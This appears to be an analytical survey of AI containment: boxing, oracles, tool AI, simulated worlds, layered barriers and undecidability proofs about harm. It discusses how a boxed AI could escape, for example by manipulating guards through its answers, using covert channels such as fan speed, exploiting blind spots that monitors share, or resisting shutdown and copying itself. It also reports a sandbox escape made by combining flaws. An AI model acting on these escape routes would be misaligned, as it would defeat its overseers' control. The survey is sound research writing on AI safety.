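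One proposal is to add code that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI with such a check would rewire them before checking. He is right that a check that always came first would prevent this. The remaining disagreement is over whether developers can build a check that a very capable system will always follow.

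Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to the one he criticises, because nobody writes their goals as a list of statements. They usually understand what people mean, as he and Pinker expected, but they do not always act on that understanding.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, if a programmer reversed the scoring in a strong chess program, it would search for ways to lose and examine positions just as deeply as before. Its skill at chess would not make it go back to trying to win.

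Pinker and LeCun accept much of this. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes, and he concludes that a superintelligence need not want to enslave anyone. By the same reasoning, it need not want to do what its makers intended. It might be extremely good at balancing its goals even if human welfare is not one of them.

An AI might also resist control without any desire to dominate. Loosemore quotes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that an advanced AI would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources unless its makers took special precautions. A goal-driven system would behave this way because staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal. Loosemore replies that only an AI that followed the infallibility doctrine would pursue efficiency so fanatically.

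The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how often real training methods would produce a dangerous one, so dangerous goals could be possible but rare in practice. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers can also aim for something easier than perfect values. To follow instructions safely, an AI mainly needs a strong motivation to reject options that would involve going rogue, and its other motives could be somewhat wrong without disaster. Developers would still have to instil that motivation, because the AI's intelligence would not supply it.

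### Intelligence and subservience

In his 1960 article, Wiener argued that a machine need not remain under people's control just because people made it. He cited learning programs that played draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He offered these programs as evidence against the belief, common among his contemporaries, that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put in.

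Wiener compared the problem to slavery. He thought slavery was cruel and also self-contradictory, because owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. He supposed that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters.

LeCun makes the opposite comparison in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants. They may be better than the scientists who direct them, but "we will still be their boss". Both comparisons depend on facts about people. An enslaved philosopher already had interests of his own, which a machine might not have. A research assistant usually shares some of the boss's aims, needs the salary and would have to obey the law even without a boss.

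The draughts programs are better evidence, though for a narrower claim. Their programmers could no longer predict or beat them but could still switch them off, and the programs could do nothing except play draughts. This shows that a machine can outperform its maker at a task and still be under the maker's control.

Wiener's argument about speed is harder to answer. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they made, but argued that this might take them longer than the machine took to act. He compared people in this position to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot sense the position of his body and so cannot stay upright. In the same way, people may have a working switch and not know until too late that they should use it.

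Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that LeCun told the BBC that even a highly advanced AI would run in a data centre "with an off switch", and that people who realised it was unsafe would not build it. Both safeguards require people to notice the danger in time. Developers can gain time by slowing a system down or requiring approval for each step, but then it does less useful work.

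### Systems grown from data

Wiener's draughts programs adjusted the weight they gave to a fixed set of factors. Developers of a modern neural network decide far fewer of the details. They choose its layout, its training data and the score it is trained to improve, but training sets the billions of parameters. Researchers often describe such systems as grown rather than designed. Developers can read every number in the finished network and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

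In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat calls neural networks "black box" systems for this reason and concludes that they can never be verifiably safe. Hunt and Yampolskiy go further and conclude that control is impossible. They argue that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They say people cannot do this with a black box, and would have to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to know what it would do.

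They are right that developers can build a system without understanding it, but people can often control something without predicting its every move. A jailer doesn't need to know a prisoner's plans if the walls are thick enough. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for alignment. Not understanding a system does make it harder to decide how strong its box has to be, because the box's designers may not know what the system can do.

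Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks that "We're building systems that we don't know how to control", as *AI Pioneer Admits* (Cooper, 2026) gives his view in its report on a June 2026 interview. Bengio and LeCun both helped invent the methods behind these systems, so knowing how the systems are built has not settled for them whether developers can control them.

### One success against every escape

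Containing a superintelligence also differs from building one because builders need only one approach to work, however many others have failed, while containment requires every way out to stay closed. A reader who answered Loosemore's essay online made a similar point about badly chosen goals, arguing that developers can probably guard against any particular disaster someone describes to them but can't expect to think of every one in advance.

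Some invented numbers show how the difference grows when several developers are involved. Suppose ten developers work independently, and each has a 20% chance of building a superintelligence. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so there is about an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose instead that all ten have succeeded, and each contains its system with 95% reliability. The chance that all ten systems stay contained is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 99%, each developer would need a reliability of about 99.9%.

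The same arithmetic applies to one developer over time. Containment with a 95% chance of holding each year has about a 60% chance of holding for ten years.

However, the 60% figure assumes that all ten developers have built a superintelligence, while the 89% figure gives each of them only a 20% chance of building one. If each developer has a 20% chance of building a system and a 5% chance of then failing to contain it, the chance of both is 1%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is about 10%, well below the 40% implied by the 60% figure. The 40% applies to a later time, when the technology has spread to everyone.

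The calculation also assumes that the developers are independent, but they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use much of the same software. If their results were perfectly linked, they would all succeed or all fail together. The chance that somebody builds a superintelligence would be only 20%, and the chance that every box holds would be 95%, which reverses the original contrast. With these figures, the chance that all the boxes hold must be between 50% and 95%, however the developers' results are linked. But one flaw in shared software could let out every system at once.

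Developers can also put several barriers around the same system. Suppose each of three independent barriers has an 80% chance of holding, and the system escapes only if all three fail. The chance of escape is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If ten developers each used such a box, the chance that all ten boxes would hold is about 92%. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a post in which LeCun made a similar argument. He wrote that robots could take over the world only through "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", comparable to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

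Layers help less if they share a weakness, such as an administrator account that controls all three. A superintelligence might defeat several layers because none of their designers had imagined what it could do. A fixed percentage also describes a random fault, such as a crack in a turbine blade, better than it describes an opponent that looks for the weakest point and can try again.

Finally, an escape need not be a catastrophe. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* holds that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If people could recover from nine out of ten escapes, the ten developers with 95% reliability would face about a 5% chance of an unrecoverable escape, compared with a 40% chance of any escape. The recovery rate is invented, like the other numbers, and would probably fall as systems became more capable. Yampolskiy rejects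 partial safety where extinction is possible, so a 5% chance would not reassure him.

The asymmetry is therefore greatest when many developers have dangerous systems with weak containment and nobody can undo an escape. Limiting the number of developers would reduce the asymmetry even if containment methods did not improve.

### Good's proviso

The statistician I. J. Good did not assume that the builders of a superintelligence would know how to control it. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention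 people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat points out that people often leave out the proviso when they quote the passage. He takes the proviso to mean that people won't know how to control the machine and will have to learn how from the machine itself. This looks circular, since they could trust its advice only if it were already docile. They might avoid the circularity by checking the advice themselves, since some advice, like a mathematical proof, is easier to check than to invent. They might also get the advice from a different, less capable system that they had better reason to trust. The advice must still get out of the box, which raises the philosopher David Chalmers's dilemma about whether a system that tells people anything useful is really sealed.

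Good later lost his optimism. He had opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In an unpublished biographical note from 1998, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

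Using one AI to contain another would help with Wiener's problem of speed, because a machine can keep up with the machine it is watching. It could also read far more records than a human team, and OpenAI already expects models to do most of its security work. Developers might let a trusted system guard a slightly stronger one, study the stronger one until they trusted it too, and then use it to guard the next. Each step would depend on the developers being right to trust the guard.

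A guard much weaker than the AI it contains may miss what that AI is doing, and a guard of equal ability may itself need guarding. Yampolskiy quotes a related argument by the economist Joshua Gans that if people face a control problem when they switch on a more powerful AI, so does an AI that switches on one more powerful than itself. Such an AI would have its own reason to work on containment or to refuse to build a successor. But it would be protecting its own goals, and this would help people only if those goals were compatible with theirs.

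Two models trained on similar data by similar methods may have the same blind spots, so developers could not count them as independent barriers. They could use another company's model as the guard, or a much simpler program for some of the work, and test the guard by staging escape attempts.

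## Whether a sealed system can still be useful

Any advice people take from a sealed system has to leave the box, if only as words on a screen. Writers on containment disagree about whether a very capable system could use that channel to escape, and about how much of the system's value people would lose by closing the channel.

### Thinking faster than the guards

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house, able to exchange only limited data with captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, Vinge argues,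 the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds outside. A guard who spends an hour considering one message gives the prisoner 114 years to plan the next. The prisoner only has to be as clever as a human, so the argument applies even to what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity", a fairly modest kind of superintelligence.

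But the prisoner also needs information, which arrives only as fast as the guards supply it. A hundred years of thought about one short message may reveal little more than the first week did. Vinge describes a related limit when he doubts that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. The guards also control the computer, so they can slow or pause it while they read. This removes the prisoner's advantage, but also the chance of getting a century of research in an hour, which is a large part of what people would want from such a machine.

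Vinge thought that building in rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine clearly less able than one without them. He expected competition to favour the more dangerous machine.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

Vinge's prisoner knows about the captors and can talk to them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a system that might know nothing about the people outside. Its makers would create it in a virtual world, where it could act freely without acting on the real one. They could watch its behavior before deciding whether to give it more access. Chalmers calls the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", in which nothing gets out even if the systems inside design cleverer successors.

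Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system has to affect people in some way to be useful or even interesting to them. They must at least be able to observe it, and observing it lets information out. The observers can also open the box, and a system that could talk to them might promise to cure diseases or save people who would otherwise die within months. He thinks a superintelligence could work out from human psychology exactly which messages would get it released. If it knew enough about people, it wouldn't need a conversation, because it could behave in ways that made its observers want to let it out.

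Its makers would therefore also have to stop information from getting in, by keeping human texts away from the system and never communicating with it. The laws of the simulated world would have to rule out any action that led outside, a condition Chalmers calls "no red pills" after the pill that frees people from a simulation in the film *The Matrix*. The world should also contain as few signs as possible that anyone designed it. Even then, Chalmers expects a superintelligence to find signs that its makers missed, or to plan for the mere possibility that it had makers. He considers it "almost certainly impossible" to confine one that wants to escape.

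The argument combines two claims. The first, that a useful system must let some information out, is true almost by definition. The second, that a superintelligence could use whatever gets out to escape, is a prediction about how easily it could influence people. A single "yes" or "no" gives it much less to work with than a long conversation, and its makers can measure how much information its answers carry. Someone can therefore accept the first claim but deny that every output carries enough information to make escape possible.

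As Yampolskiy explains in *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked in 1973 how to run an untrusted program so that it could pass information only to the program that had called it. Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, from covert channels, which designers never meant to carry information. A program that signaled by changing the speed of a cooling fan would be using a covert channel. Even if engineers closed every covert channel, Chalmers's problem would remain, because it concerns the channel people deliberately keep open.

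### How long a virtual world could hold

Chalmers is more hopeful about systems at or somewhat above human level. He thinks it reasonable to expect "at least an initial period" in which people can observe such systems without giving them control, if their makers avoid red pills and communication. He doesn't estimate how long this period would last. He suggests the time to decide what to do with the systems may come when they start designing systems as intelligent as themselves.

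If the systems looked dangerous, their makers could leave them isolated and slow the simulation down. Chalmers hesitates to recommend switching it off, because deleting conscious beings would be a form of genocide. If the systems looked safe, their makers could allow limited communication first, and later give them bodies in the real world and access to their own code.

Chalmers acknowledges that simulating a whole physical world would take enormous computing power. Simulating a simple world and running the minds as separate programs would take less. The inhabitants would find no brains when they examined their bodies, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate substances. They would also find it harder to improve themselves. Chalmers thinks this may be an advantage, since their makers could study early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

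In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that it might delay harm from the system while letting people benefit from it. Chalmers, in a 2012 reply to his critics also called *The Singularity*, praised this analysis but questioned Yampolskiy's view that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers argued that someone will probably build an unconfined system anyway, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. On this view, confinement is useful because it gives people time to find out which systems they can trust.

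The reply also suggests that leakage is a matter of degree. Chalmers imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes overnight and collect only statistics at the end. He thinks they might make these unobserved simulations fairly safe, since observation creates the greatest danger. Human developers could copy the idea by reading a few summary figures instead of watching the system live. But they would learn much less, and a system that guessed which figures they read could still use those figures to try to influence them.

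The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat above human level that would stop anyone from building further such systems until people understood the risks. Chalmers answered that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time the nanny was ready, a more capable ordinary AI would probably exist and make it obsolete. He thought only an enormous coordinated effort might avoid this, and he doubted that such an effort was feasible.

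### Oracles

The makers of an oracle accept that information will leave the box but try to restrict it to answers, which people can check or ignore. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how much safer this would make a very capable system.

The main danger is that an oracle with goals of its own could use its answers to gain influence over the people who read them. Armstrong and his co-authors find none of the available precautions sufficient, though they think every project should isolate its oracle physically. They consider it dangerous to rely naively on a simulated world. Shaping the oracle's motives seems promising to them, but they think it requires a much better understanding of how an AI's motives work. They conclude that an oracle could still be dangerous but would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI. They prefer it partly because keeping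 a system contained and accurate is a simpler problem than making an unconfined one behave well.

A later design, the counterfactual oracle, removes one reason for manipulation. After the oracle answers, a random process sometimes hides the answer from everyone. The oracle earns a reward only in those cases, when a machine compares the hidden answer with what happened. An oracle that maximizes only this reward gains nothing by influencing its readers, because it isn't rewarded for answers that anyone reads. The method suits forecasts, such as next month's wheat price, but not requests for a new drug, because nobody can find out whether a hidden design would have worked.

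In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky had doubted that building an oracle would save much effort. He thought a safe oracle would be more accurately called a "Friendly Oracle AI", where "Friendly" was his word for an AI that reliably acts in people's interests, because its makers would still have to do all the theoretical work. A system that answers very hard questions has to choose good ways of thinking about them and gather the information it needs. The wiki article *Oracle AI* summarises a similar argument. Very few of the things an oracle could believe are true, so it needs a process that selects the true ones, and that process already pursues a goal.

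Yudkowsky also asks whether the oracle considers what will happen when people act on its answers, and whether it cares about the results as they do. If it does both, its makers must already have given it human values, which is most of the work of making an unconfined AI safe. If not, people must foresee the results themselves while using powers no human could have invented, which he compares to casting spells they could not have written. He adds that even a friendly oracle could cause havoc if someone asked it how to take over the world.

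The post *Why safe oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* defends the opposite view. People with opposed values would want an unconfined AI to do very different things, but they would want much the same from an oracle, namely accurate answers, so its makers could aim for accuracy without first settling what is good. The post concedes that each side would still want the other side's oracle to refuse certain questions. A reader replied that this leaves open whose questions would be safe to answer.

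Which view is right depends on what the oracle is asked. Checking a mathematical proof requires little knowledge of what people value, and users don't need to trust the oracle's motives if they can verify the result. Planning how to end poverty requires knowing which side effects people would find unacceptable. Yudkowsky's claim is strongest for broad questions like this, and these are also the questions people would most want a superintelligence to answer.

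### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed another solution in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique. Karnofsky accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps plans routes much better than he does, but it doesn't try to achieve any goal in the world. It finds a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

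A more general tool would work out which action would best achieve the user's chosen result, then show the action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and carry the action out. Karnofsky's tool has no motives, so its makers don't need to confine it as they would a boxed oracle whose goals differed from theirs.

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain and a poor guide to anything more capable. Even the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar prize competition combined 107 algorithms, and working out why it gave a particular result would have been much harder than with Google Maps. Displaying the results is also a problem, because a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of effects, too many for anyone to read about. The tool would have to pick out the ones its user would care about, which brings back some of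 the difficulty of specifying human values.

People may also want their tools to act on their own. Autopilots and share-trading programs do so because waiting for a person to approve each step would make them slower and less useful. Karnofsky himself accepted that someone could turn a tool into an agent fairly easily.

The history of language models supports both sides of this debate. Developers trained the models to predict text, and they became useful for a wide range of tasks without anyone programming a goal into them, much as Karnofsky hoped. Developers then connected the same models to browsers and command lines and trained them to finish long tasks. The tool stage was short because customers wanted the work done for them.

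### Building a capable system in isolation

Chalmers's conditions make it hard to see how a sealed system would become capable. In a commentary on the 2010 paper, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence is rooted in constant, detailed interaction with the world through senses and actions, so a mind cut off from the world, like a brain in a vat, could not become superintelligent. If he is right, nobody has to fear the escape of a system that has always been sealed. But developers who want a very capable system must connect it to the world while they build it, which conflicts with keeping it sealed.

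Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, developers can simulate both. An AI could have a body inside the simulation and live among other intelligent systems, although this would take more computing power than simulating a brain alone. This answers the claim that a sealed system could never become very capable, but the inhabitants of a simulated world rich enough to produce great intelligence might also learn a lot from it about the people who made it.

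Live contact seems to matter less than Heylighen thought. Developers gave current models much of their ability by training them on recorded text, images and computer code. Such data can be copied onto a disconnected computer, so a developer could in principle train a model to write software and prove theorems without connecting it to the outside world.

The same conflict arises with the recordings, because they contain a lot of information about people. Chalmers warned in 2010 that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology, and such texts are now the main training material. They also cover computer security and include published discussions of how to box an AI. Developers could leave some of this out. A model trained only on mathematics would know very little about its guards, but it couldn't help a doctor or a lawyer.

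Heylighen may still be right about abilities that a system can't learn from recordings. Researchers often have to run experiments to learn facts that nobody has written down, and an agent has to practise dealing with websites that fail or people who change their minds. Developers already provide some of this practice in artificial environments. If good imitations are enough, developers will lose little by sealing a system during training. If further progress requires real laboratories and customers, the most capable systems will come from developers who gave them access to the outside world before training was finished.

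### A limited number of uses

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Alexey Turchin (2021) thinks any box will eventually fail, so he proposes using the most capable systems as rarely as possible. He counts each use, such as one answer from an oracle, as a "tick". Even enormous problems such as ageing might need only a finite number of answers. If each answer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 answers safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 is about 37%.

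Turchin also suggests ways to save ticks. For example, people could ask an oracle once for the code of a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, then use that program for the rest of the work.

Turchin models the box on a nuclear power plant, which has several levels of defence. The AI's design should be safe in itself, monitors should shut the AI down if it turns against its makers, barriers should isolate it, and last-resort measures should be ready in case it gets out. Turchin expects almost every measure to have weaknesses, but he calculates that if 30 independent measures each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them would fail is only about 4%. His example about answers requires that chance to be no more than 1 in 10,000, which by the same arithmetic would take 88 independent measures.

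The assumption about separate answers is harder to defend. A trustworthy oracle's thousandth answer should be about as safe as its first, while an oracle waiting for a chance to mislead people may need only one answer. Limiting uses gives it fewer chances and less to learn from, but the risk doesn't build up evenly with each answer, as it would with repeated throws of a die. The program that searches for drugs also counts as one answer, even though it is much longer than a "yes" or "no" and people might run it thousands of times without fully understanding it.

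Turchin guesses that a system equal to about ten people working together would be safe under the scheme, though he admits this is an intuitive bet. He thinks systems above the level of 1,000 people could break most of the defences. He doesn't offer the scheme as a way to hold a superintelligence, and he thinks an oracle with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question. He also concedes that a very effectively isolated AI would be "rather useless" except for abstract mathematics.

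The proposal makes most sense for a single careful project with a short list of valuable questions. AI companies, by contrast, sell as many answers as they can. Turchin himself expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AIs run for many years. He also worries that a good box would encourage its owners to try more dangerous experiments, much as he says helmets encourage motorcyclists to ride faster.

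### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that a temporary box could even be worse than no box. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet off the ground, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

They apply the same reasoning to safety measures for AI:

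1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of that failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false. They don't apply it to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time. A box that holds for five years could make an AI more dangerous, by giving its developers five more years to make it stronger before anything goes wrong.

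Optimists argue that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. They add that each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, like hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, while doing damage requires no precision. They expect occasional lapses even if safety roughly keeps pace with danger, and later lapses would involve more powerful systems.

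Others hope to limit the damage when a failure comes, and Cappelen and colleagues count containment as one such measure. They accept that some measures also help to prevent failure. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, so she would fall from higher up, but they might still be a good idea because she could grab them as she fell. A box could work like the handles if it slowed an escaping system or gave people an early warning.

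It may also be a mistake to judge safety measures only by the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and people can save only the village. They should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, and admit that such cases are complicated for AI. But they reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that apparent safety might attract money and bring the worst disaster sooner.

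The best reply in defence of containment is that the box may be needed only for a limited time. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* treats it as a temporary place for developing safer systems. In the climbing analogy, chalk may save the climber's life if she only has to reach a ledge. But the box must still be quite reliable. Suppose that without a box the AI is certain to fail early and do one unit of damage, while a failure of the box would come later and do ten. If the box has a 50% chance of holding until developers no longer need it, the expected damage is five units, so they would do better without it. On these invented figures, the box is worth using only if its chance of holding is above 90%. The argument of Cappelen and colleagues can therefore work without assuming that failure is certain.

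The argument depends much more on the premise that safety measures lead to more powerful systems. If rival companies would build equally powerful systems without boxes, leaving out the box would not keep systems weaker. The premise is most plausible when a company or regulator allows a stronger model because the box has held so far. Developers could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how capable a system each box may hold, and by not raising that limit just because a year has passed without an escape.

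## What mathematics proves about perfect containment

Alfonseca and colleagues give a mathematical version of the claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They derive it from a theorem about the halting problem that the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936. Both arguments are short and require no mathematical training to follow.

### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 finishes, or halts, but one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number runs for ever. The halting problem is to find a general method that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will halt.

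Running the program and watching it is not such a method. If the program halts, we will eventually see it halt, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never. Consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, notes that nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but this doesn't settle whether the program will ever stop.

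Turing showed that no general method can predict whether a program will eventually stop. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) begins its version of his argument by supposing that someone has written a perfect predictor. Someone else then writes a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The program loops forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. Either way the prediction is wrong, so the predictor was not perfect. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it also applies to one written by a superintelligence.

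Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every case in finite time. Individual cases can still be easy, as with the two counting programs.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that receives data about the state of the world, D, and acts on the result. They take it for granted that someone has defined harm precisely. Their proof runs as follows:

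1. Suppose that a function called Harm(R, D) always works. For any program and input, it returns TRUE if running the program on that input would harm people and FALSE if it would not. It does this in a finite time, without letting the program affect the outside world.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm with two instructions. The first runs T on I. The second runs HarmHumans, a procedure that certainly harms people and takes a finite time.
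4. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and harms people. If T never halts, HaltHarm never gets past its first instruction and harms nobody.
5. Harm, applied to HaltHarm with T and I as its input, therefore returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
6. Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nobody can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

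This shows that harm is undecidable. To extend the result to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues define a second function, Control(R, D), which lets a program run if and only if the program doesn't harm people. Control relies on Harm, which cannot exist. Any other design for Control would also fail, because anyone could use it to decide whether a program was harmful by checking whether Control let it run, and harm is undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can run any program that any computer can run, and that its programming language includes a harmful operation, so that the machine can behave in all the ways the proof requires. They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance of it.

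The conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment, which requires judging each program before it starts and allowing every harmless one. An ordinary box does neither. An engineer could contain HaltHarm by letting it run and blocking its second instruction if it got that far, without knowing in advance whether it would. Pérez-Acle lists such monitors among the mechanisms that still work despite the theorems. But real harm seldom comes from an instruction labelled as harmful, and a monitor can block a forbidden command much more easily than it can recognise a helpful-looking message that will lead someone to do harm a month later.

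In the journal version of the argument, Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that people have confined a superintelligence perfectly, and ask whether experts could test it and verify that it was harmless before letting it out. The theorem rules out a general method for verifying this, so it concerns when to release the system rather than how well it can be confined. They also made their wording more careful, changing what they described as impossible in principle from "such containment" in the 2016 preprint to "total containment" in 2021.

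### Recognising a superintelligence

Harm is one of many undecidable properties. Rice's theorem (1953) covers every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No general method can answer such a question for all programs. One example, from *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), is whether a program ever outputs the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

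Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no general test can determine whether a machine displays superintelligence, because that depends on what the machine does. They conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

This weakens the theorem as evidence that containment is harder than construction. No procedure can correctly sort every possible program as harmless or not, or as superintelligent or not. But building a superintelligence takes only one working example, and its makers could learn what they had built from what it did. The theorem doesn't rule out containment by that easier standard either, since it would take only one capable system in one box that holds. Containment looks harder only if people judge it by the strict standard and construction by the easier one.

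If developers don't know what they have built, that still matters more for containment, because they may put a superintelligence in a box designed for something much weaker.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. The theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's answers, and Fox thinks intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, even if its answers had been just as impressive. Fox also defines a contained machine as one that doesn't expose dangerous information, either in its answers or while working them out, so two programs could give identical answers even though only one is contained. Fox leaves open whether a general method could detect intelligence or containment, but suspects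 that containment is undecidable anyway.

Fox's objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. Fox also accepts that containment is undecidable if it means only that a machine's output never harms people. Adding speed to the definition of intelligence may not make a general test possible. An examiner could check whether a system answered one question in time, but there are infinitely many questions. In practice, developers use a limited set of tests, which can reveal that a system has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

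### What the theorem leaves open

An undecidable problem can have many solvable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, which are very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before they halt. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of internal states. When the paper was written, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others looked as if they would never halt, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that the best known machine was the five-state busy beaver.

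Developers may likewise be able to prove that one particular program is harmless. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain why testing can't replace such a proof. One successful attack shows that a program is unsafe, but no list of failed attacks can show that it is safe, because safety is a claim about every possible attack. (In the title, Π₁ stands for claims about all cases and Σ₁ for claims that at least one case exists.) They point out that OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its models escaped in July 2026 by combining previously unknown flaws.

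Kang and Kim also prove that a better search doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an AI looks for attacks on a program and declares it safe if a limited search finds none. A better AI will find more flaws within the same limit, but any such AI, however well trained, will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. This supports Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk.

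The theorem can apply even to a single fixed program. The proof uses one program, HaltHarm, and changes only its input. Much the same applies to an AI that can do something dangerous and runs any code its users supply, even if nobody ever changes the AI's own code. To avoid the problem, developers have to limit what the program can do, for example by giving it no dangerous operations.

The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day. They accept that approximate checks are possible, but say that even the best checker would have an error rate as small as anyone likes but never zero. They are not sure that people's everyday confidence in software would be justified for a superintelligence, which could adapt in ways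 that are hard to foresee.

An experiment by Pérez-Acle suggests why the two cases might differ. Only 1.6% of its 2.2 million randomly generated programs ever performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running each for 128 steps missed none. Random programs rarely delay their violations for long. The theorem matters most for programs written to defeat the checker, and an AI that wanted to escape could write such programs.

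### A cautious filter

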